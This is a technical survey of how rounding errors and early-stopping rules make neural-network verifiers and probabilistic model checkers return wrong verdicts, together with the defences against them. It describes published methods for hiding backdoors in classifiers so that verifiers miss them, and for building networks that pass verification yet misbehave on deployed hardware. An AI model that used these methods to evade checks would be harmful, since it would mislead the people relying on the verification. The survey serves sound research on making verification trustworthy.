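The tools in both competitions compute their bounds in rounded arithmetic, and the networks they check also run in rounded arithmetic. Rounding in either the tool or the deployed network can therefore make a verdict wrong, and correcting for the tool's rounding does not account for the network's.

### How a computer rounds a sum

A floating-point number consists of a fixed number of binary digits and an exponent that sets the position of the binary point. The 64-bit format has 53 digits, and the 32-bit format, which most networks use, has 24. With 53 digits, a computer can store every whole number up to 2⁵³, about 9 × 10¹⁵, but between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴ it can store only the even ones.

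The number 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between two numbers that the computer can store, 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2. The standard rule for ties picks the one whose last stored digit is 0, which here is 2⁵³. The 1 vanishes, and if the computer adds another 1, that vanishes too. Adding the two 1s first preserves them:

(2⁵³ + 1) + 1 = 2⁵³
(1 + 1) + 2⁵³ = 2⁵³ + 2

Rounding can change a network's classification when machines add the same numbers in different orders. Suppose a network's score for "stop" is 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 − 2⁵³ and its score for "go" is always 1. The exact score for "stop" is 2, so "stop" should win. A machine that adds from left to right gets 0, so "go" wins, while a machine that adds the two 1s first gets the correct score. Both machines run the same network and follow the standard for floating-point arithmetic.

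Trained networks rarely contain numbers of this size. Rounding usually changes only the last few digits of their results, which affects the classification only if two scores are almost equal.

### Outward rounding

A verifier can ensure that its intervals contain the exact values by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which is called outward rounding. With three decimal places, 1/3 becomes [0.333, 0.334], and multiplying by 3 gives [0.999, 1.002], which contains the true answer of 1. Ordinary rounding gives 0.333 and then 0.999, so a verifier that relied on it would wrongly report that the result is below 1.

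The price is wider intervals, because each operation may add a little. For the sum above, the width depends on the order in which the verifier adds:

| Order of addition | Ordinary result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | [2⁵³ + 2, 2⁵³ + 2] |

Both intervals contain the exact sum, 2⁵³ + 2, so both are correct.

### Attacks on MIPVerify in 2020 and 2021

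MIPVerify does not round outward, and the optimiser that solves its mixed-integer programs uses ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained networks in the normal way and searched for false UNSATs caused by the resulting rounding errors.

The networks classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). From each dataset, Jia and Rinard took 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust. They dimmed each image until the proof only just succeeded, and tried to get close enough that changing the brightness factor by another ten-millionth would make the proof fail. Near such an image there is an allowed input for which a wrong class scores almost as high as the correct one. Jia and Rinard took this input from MIPVerify and changed its pixels at random, by at most 2 × 10⁻⁷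 at a time, until rounding errors made the real network choose a wrong class.

They repeated the search for five standard ways of computing a convolution, two on an ordinary processor and three on a graphics processor, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 cases, they found an input that changed the network's answer even though MIPVerify had ruled out any such input. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82, and the other four methods accounted for 8 to 18 each. The same UNSAT verdict can therefore be true with one library routine and false with another. They would probably have found more cases if MIPVerify had not often run out of time before the search got close enough to the edge.

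Looser bounds gave some protection against wrong verdicts. CROWN, the incomplete method from which α,β-CROWN developed, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove robustness for images so close to not being robust. This protection failed when Jia and Rinard chose the weights themselves. They built a network that CROWN proved robust and found violations with all five ways of computing the network's output.

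A year later, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used rounding to hide a large change in behaviour. Their networks contain a switch that depends on whether a small number is rounded away when added to a huge one. MIPVerify's optimiser rounded it away and treated the switch as permanently off, while the deployed network added the numbers in an order that preserved it. MIPVerify gave the wrong verdict with all three optimisers they tried, at every setting of the simplest design.

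They then added the switch to a digit classifier as a backdoor. If the top left pixel was brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network returned the next digit instead of the right one. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images were open to attack by changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the same figure as without the backdoor. The true figure was 100%, since an attacker could always brighten that pixel enough to trigger the backdoor.

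As a defence, Zombori and colleagues proposed changing every weight at random by about one part in a billion. The huge numbers then no longer cancel exactly, and the switch stops depending on rounding. About half of these changes permanently disable the backdoor. The other half leave it working but detectable, and in a test of one such network MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of the images. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. The defence works against this design, but Zombori and colleagues expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

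The leading tools have changed since then, but most still do not guard against rounding errors. Bound propagation has largely replaced the purely optimiser-based approach, and with outward rounding it is immune to attacks that exploit an optimiser's mistakes. However, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Marabou, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own computation.

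### Correct bounds on the wrong arithmetic

Bánhelyi and Jelasity, who had worked on the 2021 attack, wrote *No Soundness in the Real World* with Attila Szász. They argue that a verifier that rounds outward everywhere can still be unsound in practice. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact real-number output, and practically sound if its bounds contain whatever the deployed machine computes.

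In the table above, a verifier that adds the two 1s first gets an interval containing only 2⁵³ + 2, which is the exact sum. A deployed machine that adds from left to right gets 2⁵³, which lies outside the interval. The verifier's bound is therefore correct for exact arithmetic but does not hold for that machine.

Outward rounding covers the deployed result if the verifier uses the same precision and order of operations, because rounding to the nearest number never goes below rounding down or above rounding up. The guarantee fails when either differs. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic, but a verifier working in 64 bits computes 2²⁴ + 1 exactly, so its interval contains only that value and excludes the deployed result.

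The networks that Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built exploit this difference. One part of each network performs a calculation whose rounded result depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and that result switches the network's behaviour. The network is harmless in the arithmetic that the verifier models, but misbehaves on a machine whose arithmetic differs, even without a special input. The three researchers proved that interval analysis and its variants lack practical soundness, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. MIPVerify's failures in four of five settings come from the same experiments.

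Practical soundness takes more computation because the verifier has to cover every way the machine might carry out the calculation. Ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 different ways, counting a + b and b + a as the same. A layer may add thousands of numbers for each neuron, and a graphics processor that splits the work among parallel units may not use the same order every time. Zombori and colleagues had already pointed out that the number of possible executions can grow exponentially.

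A faster method uses one error allowance that holds for every order of summation. The rounding error in a sum of n products is at most about n · u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of a single operation, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. For 1,000 products, the allowance is about 0.006% of that sum. But the formula assumes the worst case in every sum, and the allowances build up from layer to layer. The verifier may therefore fail to prove some properties that hold, which is the same trade-off between speed and completeness found in verification generally.

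### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies networks that are too large for most verifiers. It adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common class. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the most common class has a probability of at least p, then no change to the input smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

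The proof assumes that no classifier can reliably tell which of several nearby inputs a noisy copy came from. But rounding can reveal information about the original input. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding noise to an input of 0 can give 10⁻¹⁰, but adding noise to an input of 1 can't, because the noise would have to be close to −1, where the format stores only multiples of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A network designed to detect these rounding effects can often recognise the original input despite the noise, and the certificate may then be false.

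Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein described this problem in 2023 and proposed a fix for inputs whose values lie on a fixed grid, such as the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image. If the noise is also restricted to a grid, the computer can add it without rounding, so the sum contains no rounding errors that could reveal the original input.

Rounding can also inflate the radius itself, in smoothing and in other methods that compute one. Murray cites work by Jiankai Jin and colleagues, who found adversarial examples in the gap between the computed radius and the true one. A certifier can avoid this error by using outward rounding to compute an interval for the radius and reporting the lower end.

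### Safety margins

The simplest way to allow for rounding errors is to verify a slightly larger range than one claims. For example, an engineer could verify a network for input changes of up to 0.1 but claim robustness only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because nobody has established how large the verifier's error can be, and the network's designer can scale its scores to enlarge the effect of rounding.

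A margin is more useful if the tool calculates how large it must be. PyRAT does this for its own arithmetic by rounding outward, but offers this guarantee only on a CPU. This supports a claim of theoretical soundness, but the argument of Szász and colleagues still applies whenever the deployed network uses a different precision or order of operations.

Murray calculates a margin for the deployed network as well. His method starts from a Lipschitz constant L, a number that limits how fast the lead of the winning class can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is m, then in exact arithmetic no change smaller than ε can alter the class as long as m > L · ε. Murray's check is stricter:

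m > L · ε + E₁ + E₂

E₁ bounds the rounding error at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every other allowed input. With a lead of 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the exact check passes because the lead exceeds Lε = 1.5 by 0.5. Murray's check passes only if E₁ + E₂ is less than 0.5. Both bounds hold for any order of addition, and a separate check rules out numbers too large for the format.

The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each check certified for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measurements to tighten the allowances.

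| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | With rounding allowance | With allowance and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

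Allowing for rounding error loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10, whose images contain far more numbers relative to the size of the change being certified. In 64-bit arithmetic, the allowance lost no certificates. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified nothing, which is a serious limitation because many accelerators use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Each check takes a few milliseconds on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of up to a few minutes per network.

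An older verifier, ERAN, also accounts for rounding in the deployed network, but it adds an allowance to every product in its analysis, and these allowances accumulate quickly. In ERAN's 32-bit mode, the share of images that the network classified correctly and ERAN verified was 90.46% for MNIST but at most 0.02% for each of the four other image networks Murray tried.

All such guarantees depend on assumptions about arithmetic. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used framework, replaces extremely small 32-bit numbers with zero, which is not the default in the floating-point standard. He extended the theory to cover this case, but it still does not cover fused operations or special-purpose hardware.

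### Verifying the C code

Another approach is to verify the program that computes the network instead of a mathematical description of the network. A C program normally fixes the type of every number and the order of every operation, so verification doesn't depend on assumptions about them. Software verifiers already check C programs for errors such as failed assertions, and many model floating-point arithmetic at the level of individual bits.

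The activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but a slightly larger input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994, because adding 1 to the larger input rounds the denominator up. A verifier that uses real arithmetic would prove that SoftSign never decreases, which is false for the 32-bit program.

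Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs with known answers. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The property to be checked is true in 450 of them and false in 462. For functions of a single input, the researchers found the answer by trying every 32-bit number. For most of the others, they either built the network so that the answer was known or had a counterexample they could run. Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time per program.

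| Verifier | Correct | False UNSAT | False SAT | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

Of the 1,018 definite verdicts, 225 (22%) were wrong. That is about thirty times the error rate of the network verifiers at VNN-COMP 2026, excluding Agate, although the two sets of problems are too different for a close comparison. Nearly all the errors were false SATs. PeSCo's ten false UNSATs were all on networks that encode logic puzzles, and it returned no correct verdicts on those networks.

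Many of the errors had little to do with rounding. In 180 of the programs, the code calls functions from C's mathematical library, such as the exponential, and a verifier can't reason properly about a function's result without its definition. When Manino and colleagues supplied the source code of one such library, nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong verdicts on these programs disappeared. CPAChecker and PeSCo returned more verdicts than before, but most of them were wrong.

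The other obstacle is size. On average, verifiers correctly solved 42% of the problems about single layers but fewer than 10% of those in each category of whole networks. No verifier solved any of the 35 problems about networks that estimate probability densities, although the hidden layers of those networks have only 32 to 64 neurons each.

Known answers have also helped developers find bugs. The versions of ESBMC from around 2022 and 2023 contained a faulty proof method that produced many wrong verdicts, and nobody noticed until the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. The number of wrong verdicts then fell from 295 to zero. It rose to ten in 2025, when ESBMC solved 231 problems correctly, and returned to zero in 2026, when it solved only 114. (The researchers also help to develop ESBMC, but they ran the published versions without changes.)

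### Making every machine compute the same result

Engineers can also remove the uncertainty from the deployed network by making every machine perform the same operations in the same order, which leaves a verifier only one execution to model. *TAO* (2025) describes libraries of reproducible operations, and a method that records rounding decisions during training so that another graphics processor can replay them exactly. Both slow the computation and take considerable engineering work, so TAO, a system for checking that a remote computer ran a network as claimed, instead accepts any result within calculated error limits.

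Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the network's values to a coarse grid. If the grid's steps are more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest grid point removes the error, and all machines compute the same values. Verifiers can then be both sound and complete for the network as it runs, as some already are for networks whose weights and activations take only two values. But researchers have worked much less on training and verifying such networks than on ordinary ones.

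Performing arithmetic operations in a fixed order makes the result predictable but doesn't eliminate rounding errors. A verifier that models exact arithmetic can still be wrong about a machine that always rounds the same way, so it needs to model that machine's precision and order of operations.

### How far ordinary networks are affected

For a network that nobody has tampered with, the risk depends on how often a proof succeeds by less than the rounding error. In Jia and Rinard's experiment, the search overcame every remaining lead of the correct class below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, and the largest lead it overcame was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. They deliberately adjusted each image's brightness to make the leads this narrow, so their 82 successes in 320 cases are weak evidence of how often the problem would occur with unadjusted images.

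Verifiers, however, often produce inputs close to the boundary between satisfying and violating a property. Manino and colleagues converted two VNN-COMP benchmarks to C and reran the counterexamples that competing tools had found. For 2 of 208 false properties, about 1%, none of the counterexamples still worked. Other counterexamples may exist, so rounding had not necessarily made these properties true, but the violations already found were too small to persist when the implementation changed. VNN-COMP allows a tolerance on outputs to account for such cases.

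The best evidence on ordinary test images comes from Murray, who tested a certifier that computes in exact fractions, so that only the network's own rounding could cause a false certificate. He found false certificates for each of three normally trained networks, but only for input changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. He then searched around every certified test image, more than 22,000 in all, and found no violations within the limits used in practice (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141).

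He next altered the same networks by adding a large constant in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, and the certifier's results hardly changed, but the rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The same search now refuted the certificates of 24 images for the digit network, 204 for the clothing network and 370 for the photograph network (7.9% of its certified images). The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the change.

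Murray's clean result for unaltered networks applies less well to complete verifiers. His certifier uses loose bounds and rejects inputs near the edge, as CROWN did with the dimmed images, whereas a tool such as α,β-CROWN attempts proofs up to the edge. Lower precision also increases the risk of false certificates. In 16-bit arithmetic, they appeared for changes of up to 9 × 10⁻³, thousands of times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic, though still below the limits used in practice.

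A company that trains its own 32-bit network and verifies it by a wide margin therefore has little reason to worry about rounding. But a regulator or customer who receives a network from someone else can't assume that its rounding errors are small, and a verifier that models exact arithmetic can't detect large ones. Murray's rounding-aware check can detect them, as long as the deployed machine follows the arithmetic that the check assumes. The check certified none of the test images for the altered networks.

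## Wrong probabilities from probabilistic model checkers

Rounding affects probabilistic model checkers too, but their best-known errors would occur even in exact arithmetic. For years, the algorithm that most of them used by default could stop too early and report a probability that was wrong by almost any amount.

### From a learned policy to a Markov chain

A Markov decision process lists the states a system can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of what follows each action. A policy picks the actions. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that could describe a delivery robot at a junction. The robot can try to take the upper route, which succeeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it at the junction. From the upper route, it reaches its destination with probability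 0.8 and ends up on the lower route with probability 0.2. It can also take the lower route directly from the junction. Once on the lower route, it can return to the junction or press on, which gets it to its destination or leaves it stuck for good, with probability 0.5 each.

As with the warehouse robot in the first section, only chance remains once a policy has settled every choice. The result is called a Markov chain, and this model yields four different ones:

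| Choice at the junction | Choice on the lower route | Probability of getting stuck | Probability of arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper route | return | 0 | 1 |
| upper route | press on | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| lower route | press on | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| lower route | return | 0 | 0 |

With the last policy, the robot goes back and forth forever.

If the policy is a neural network, a program can run the network once in every reachable state and record the action it picks. This needs no bounds on the network's outputs, because the list of states is finite. The recorded actions include the effects of rounding, but these may not match the deployed robot's actions if its hardware or software rounds differently. A policy that remembers earlier steps takes more work, because its memory must be part of the state.

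The model checker then computes the probability that the chain ever reaches a bad state. If something other than the policy, such as another vehicle, still has choices, the model remains an MDP and the tool computes the worst case over those choices. A typical question is whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state is less than 0.1 (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020, *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*). Storm's main competitors include PRISM, which dates from 2001, and mcsta, which is part of the Modest Toolset.

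### Value iteration and its stopping rule

The usual method is value iteration. It gives each bad state the value 1 and every other state the value 0, then repeatedly replaces each remaining value with the average of its successors' values, weighted by their probabilities:

x_new(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′)

In an MDP, the update takes the largest such average over the available actions. After k updates, x(s) is the highest probability of reaching a bad state within k steps. It never exceeds the true value and gets closer with every update, but it may never reach it, so the tool needs a rule for stopping. For a long time, tools stopped once an update barely changed the values.

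Suppose that in each time step a robot finishes its job with probability δ = 10⁻⁷, breaks down with the same probability, and otherwise carries on. Finishing and breaking down are equally likely, so the probability of a breakdown is 1/2. Value iteration computes

x₀ = 0, xₖ₊₁ = δ + (1 − 2δ) · xₖ

The first update gives x₁ = 10⁻⁷. A tool that stops when successive values differ by less than 10⁻⁶ will stop here and report a breakdown probability of 10⁻⁷. When checking whether the probability is below 0.001, it then returns a false UNSAT.

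A relative rule, which stops when the change is less than a millionth of the current value, does better but still returns 0.083, a sixth of the true value, after about 912,000 steps. Any fixed threshold fails if δ is small enough. Before starting, a tool could remove the single loop in this example, but progress can be just as slow when the loop passes through many states.

Ralf Wimmer and colleagues mentioned the problem in 2008, and Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege demonstrated it with an example in 2014. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes that it also affects practical benchmarks. Value iteration remains popular because it can handle large models, and *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) still lists variants of it as the default in PRISM and Storm.

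### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration, which also dates from 2014, runs the same update twice. One run starts from 0 and gives lower bounds, and the other starts from 1 and gives upper bounds. The tool stops when the two are close enough. For the robot that breaks down:

| Steps | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.9999999 |
| 1 million | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 10 million | 0.432 | 0.568 |
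| 69.1 million | 0.4999995 | 0.5000005 |

The method is slow here, but stopping early does no harm, because the true value always lies between the bounds.

In an MDP, the upper bounds may never come down to the true probabilities. In the delivery example, the highest probability of getting stuck is 0.5, but the upper bounds for the junction and the lower route both start at 1 and stay there. The robot can move from either place to the other with certainty, so each update copies a 1 between them. Tools therefore merge any group of states in which the system could choose to circulate forever. Merging the junction and the lower route removes this copying, and the upper bound falls to 0.5. For a Markov chain, tools only need to find the states that can never reach a bad state and set their values to 0.

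Two later methods often need fewer steps. For each state, sound value iteration tracks the probability x of reaching a bad state within k steps and the probability y that the outcome is still undecided after k steps. It uses the smallest and largest values of x / (1 − y) across states to bound the probability of reaching a bad state in the undecided cases. With only one undecided state, the two values are equal, so a single step gives 10⁻⁷ / (2 × 10⁻⁷), which is exactly 1/2.

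Optimistic value iteration runs ordinary value iteration, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and applies one update to the guess. If no state's value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound. For the robot, a guess of 0.4 rises to 0.40000002 and fails, while a guess of 0.6 falls to 0.59999998 and passes. After a failed guess, the method iterates further and tries again.

### Rounding errors in the sound methods

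These methods are sound in theory, but the tools ran them in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. In *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Hartmanns (2021) tested three tools on a simplified version of a model by Wimmer and colleagues. The model is a short chain of states that reaches the goal with probability 1/2 + γⁿ⁺², where γ is a probability in the model and n sets the chain's length. With γ = 10⁻⁶ and n = 1, this probability is 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁸, which rounds to 1/2 in 64-bit arithmetic. The tools checked the property that the probability is at most 1/2. This property is false, so a tool that accepts it has returned a false UNSAT.

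| Tool | Default mode | Sound mode | Exact mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM 4.7 | wrong | right for ε of 10⁻¹¹ or more, otherwise wrong | right |
| Storm 1.6.4 | wrong | wrong | right |
| mcsta 3.1 | not reported | wrong | not reported |

Here ε is the precision the user requests, so asking PRISM for a more precise result turned a right answer into a wrong one. If the limit lies between the final lower and upper bounds, the verdict should be "unknown", but none of the three tools seemed to make this simple check.

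An excess of 10⁻¹⁸ over a limit of 1/2 has no practical importance in itself, but it matters more when the result feeds into another calculation. For example, a model checker may have to compute the probability of reaching a state from which the risk of failure is at most 1/2. If it wrongly counts a state whose risk is just over 1/2, the computed probability can change from 0 to 1. The effect doesn't depend on tiny probabilities in the model, because γ = 0.01 and n = 7 give the same excess of 10⁻¹⁸. Hartmanns points out that chains of repeated attempts like this one are common in models of communication protocols.

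The remedy is to apply the outward rounding described in the previous section to both runs of interval iteration. With this rounding, every version of Hartmanns's program returned "unknown" on the test model. The rounding can also make the bounds stop moving before they are as close as the user asked, in which case the tool returns a wider interval than requested.

How much safe rounding slows the model checker depends on the hardware. On most processors the rounding direction is a global setting that takes time to switch. A standard test model has 41 states and needs 7 million iterations, so switching twice for each state in every iteration would mean 574 million switches. Updating all the lower bounds first and then all the upper bounds reduces this to 14 million. Across 31 benchmark problems on an Intel laptop, switching for each state roughly doubled the running time, even with the fastest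 switching instructions. Grouping the updates removed nearly all of the time spent switching, but the grouped version was up to twice as slow as the original for other reasons. Newer processors with the AVX-512 instruction set can set the direction in each operation, and on these the safe version was almost as fast as the unsafe one.

Java, C# and Python offer no control over the rounding direction, so Hartmanns wrote the new code in C. The C compiler could still compute a value before the code changed the rounding direction and reuse it afterwards with the wrong rounding, so he inspected the machine code by hand.

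### Wrong long-run averages in PRISM

PRISM also calculates how much of its time a system spends in each state in the long run, such as the share of time a robot is out of service. It used a similar stopping rule for these calculations and made similar errors.

Suppose a system has two states, A and B, and leaves A with probability 10⁻⁸ per step and B with probability 2 × 10⁻⁸. In the long run it spends 2/3 of its time in A. The power method starts with a guess for the share of time spent in each state, say 1/2, and repeatedly computes the shares one step later. The first step changes them by only 5 × 10⁻⁹, so a tool that stops when the change is small reports about 1/2 for A.

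*Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (Meggendorfer, 2023) reports that PRISM gave wrong stationary probabilities for a four-state Markov chain. The correct values were about 1/9, 2/9, 4/9 and 2/9, but PRISM's "explicit" engine stopped immediately and returned about 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3. The default engine found the correct values after about 100 million iterations, but on a slightly different chain it also stopped immediately and returned a wrong answer.

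There is no known general test for whether the power method is close to the answer. Meggendorfer instead assigns a reward of 1 to each visit to the chosen state and computes the average reward per step. That average equals the share of time the system spends in the state, and value iteration gives lower and upper bounds on it. This approach was faster than PRISM on some models and slower on others.

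### How often the tools disagree with known answers

No error rate is known for ordinary use of probabilistic model checkers. The largest public comparisons of these tools come from the QComp competition. The 2020 edition had nine tools and 100 problems, and it recorded wrong results but published no overall ranking. *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, by Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, describes its separate tracks for different guarantees.

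Storm was the only entrant in the track for exact answers, and it made no errors. In the track for results accurate to one part in a million, mcsta, PRISM, Storm and PET made no errors, but a version of Storm with its automatic choice of method switched off made one. In a track that demanded nearly full 64-bit precision, mcsta returned nine wrong results, Storm three, and the version of Storm without automatic choice seven. mcsta had run value iteration until the numbers stopped changing, but on several models they stopped only because the next change was rounded away. Tools also returned wrong results in a looser track that allowed ordinary value iteration. All these counts are minimums, because some problems had no reference answer.

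The scoring in the 2019 competition could reward speed over guaranteed accuracy. The competition accepted ordinary value iteration, and the organisers had published the answers, so an entrant could have chosen the loosest threshold that still gave an acceptable result for each problem. Ordinary users can't do this because they don't know the answers in advance. The participants agreed on a common threshold instead, but tools using guaranteed methods were still slower than tools without them.

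More recently, Hartmanns and colleagues ran Storm and mcsta on 80 problems, 71 of which had a reference answer. They counted a result as wrong if it was off by more than 0.1% of the true value.

| Method | Wrong results, Storm | Wrong results, mcsta |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 5 | 7 |
| Optimistic value iteration | 0 | 2 |
| Sound value iteration | 0 | 13 |
| Interval iteration | 0 | 12 |

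With ordinary value iteration, 6% of Storm's answers and 9% of mcsta's were wrong. A typical user would probably see lower rates, because Hartmanns and colleagues deliberately included problems on which some algorithms fail.

In mcsta, two of the sound methods made more errors than the unsound one. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute this at least partly to bugs in the code that merges states among which a system could cycle forever, and they were working on a fix. Storm's error-free results show that the methods themselves were not the cause. A learned policy that fixes every choice leaves a Markov chain, which doesn't need the merging step, so it should avoid this bug.

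These comparisons don't show whether PRISM and Storm still fail on the models from 2021 and 2023. Both models have only a few states, so a user can test an installed version on them before relying on it.

Random testing could reveal more of these errors. Donaldson describes a fuzzing campaign that found fifty bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, but no comparable campaign is known for probabilistic model checkers. They would suit this kind of testing because exact modes can supply the right answer for small random models. Comparing a tool's exact and inexact modes would still miss bugs in the code that reads the model, because both modes share that code.

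Simulation can independently check a single result. A run of the robot that breaks down takes about 5 million steps on average, and about half of the runs end in a breakdown, so a few runs would discredit a reported probability of 10⁻⁷. But simulation can't confirm very small probabilities, because estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10⁻¹⁰ would take hundreds of billions of runs.

### Exact arithmetic

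A tool can avoid rounding by storing every number as a fraction of whole numbers. This works poorly with value iteration because the fractions keep getting longer. In the breakdown example, each step can add seven digits to the denominator, so it could have seven million digits after a million steps. Solving the equation x = δ + (1 − 2δ)x directly gives x = 1/2. Exact methods therefore solve equations instead, but large models have millions of them.

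Storm's optimistic value iteration and interval iteration each solved 77 of the 80 problems. Its rational search, which turns approximate values into candidate fractions and checks them exactly, solved only 25 within 15 minutes. Exact solvers for linear programs, which state the whole problem as linear inequalities, solved even fewer. SoPlex solved ten in its exact mode, and Z3 solved one.

Linear programming and policy iteration, which improves a policy step by step until no change helps, are exact in theory but not when computed with rounded numbers. Hartmanns and colleagues built a model with two chains of n states, one leading to a good end and the other to a bad one. Each step along a chain succeeds with probability 1/2 and otherwise sends the system back to the start. From any state in the chains, the system can also jump to one of the two ends, each with probability 1/2.

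The best policy walks along the chains and jumps only from the last state before the bad end. It wins twice as often as it loses, so the true answer is 2/3. But with n = 20, the system gets close to a given end only once in about 500,000 tries, so the policy's small advantage is easily lost. Value iteration returned 0.5. Storm's ordinary policy iteration failed for n above 20, the optimiser Gurobi failed for n above 18, and all the other solvers that use rounded arithmetic failed at some equal or larger n. Tightening the tolerances of Gurobi and another solver, HiGHS, only moved the failure to larger n. Storm's exact mode gave the right answer but took longer.

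### Interval iteration with a machine-checked proof

Outward rounding protects against rounding errors but not against mistakes in the algorithm or the program. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both. The published outline of sound value iteration has an omission that affects only one of the 78 models in the standard benchmark set. mcsta's own interval iteration for expected rewards failed to converge on some inputs.

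They therefore wrote interval iteration in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved it correct. They refined it in small steps, proving each one, until they had code in LLVM, a low-level language from which compilers produce machine code. The final theorem covers the rounded arithmetic and guarantees that, for every state of a well-formed model, the true probability lies between the two numbers the code returns. They proved only for exact real arithmetic that these bounds meet, because rounding can stop them early.

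The verified code now runs inside mcsta. Kohlen and colleagues compared it with two unverified versions on 49 problems with between 1 million and 100 million states. It was about as fast as both, and no run reached the ten-minute limit. Earlier verified programs of this kind were often orders of magnitude slower. The verified code used about 20% more memory than mcsta's original version and almost the same amount as the unverified version with outward rounding. The lower and upper bounds always came within 10⁻⁶ of each other before the limit of 10 million iterations. On the breakdown example, stopping at that limit would give a correct but imprecise interval, from 0.432 to 0.568.

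The proof leaves parts of mcsta unverified, including the code that reads the model and the code that converts its probabilities to rounded bounds. The transformation that merges states is also unverified, although colleagues had already verified the search for the groups to merge. Hartmanns and colleagues suspected merging of causing wrong results, so the guarantee is strongest for Markov chains, where mcsta doesn't need to merge states.

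### Certificates for probabilities

The alternative to verifying the model checker is to check each result. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025), Storm outputs a value for every state, and a separate program applies one update to these values in exact arithmetic. If no value rises, all of them are valid upper bounds on the true probabilities. Optimistic value iteration applies the same test to its guesses. The test rejects the false result from the breakdown example, because one update roughly doubles the value 10⁻⁷.

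For a lower bound, the update must not reduce any value, but this is not enough. If a certificate gave the value 1 to a state that only returns to itself, the update would leave it at 1, although the system never reaches the target from there. The certificate therefore also gives each state a distance to the target, which must be finite if the state's value is above 0. The looping state can't have a finite distance. The checker tests the distances with a similar one-step rule. Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that valid certificates imply correct bounds and generated a verified checker from the proof.

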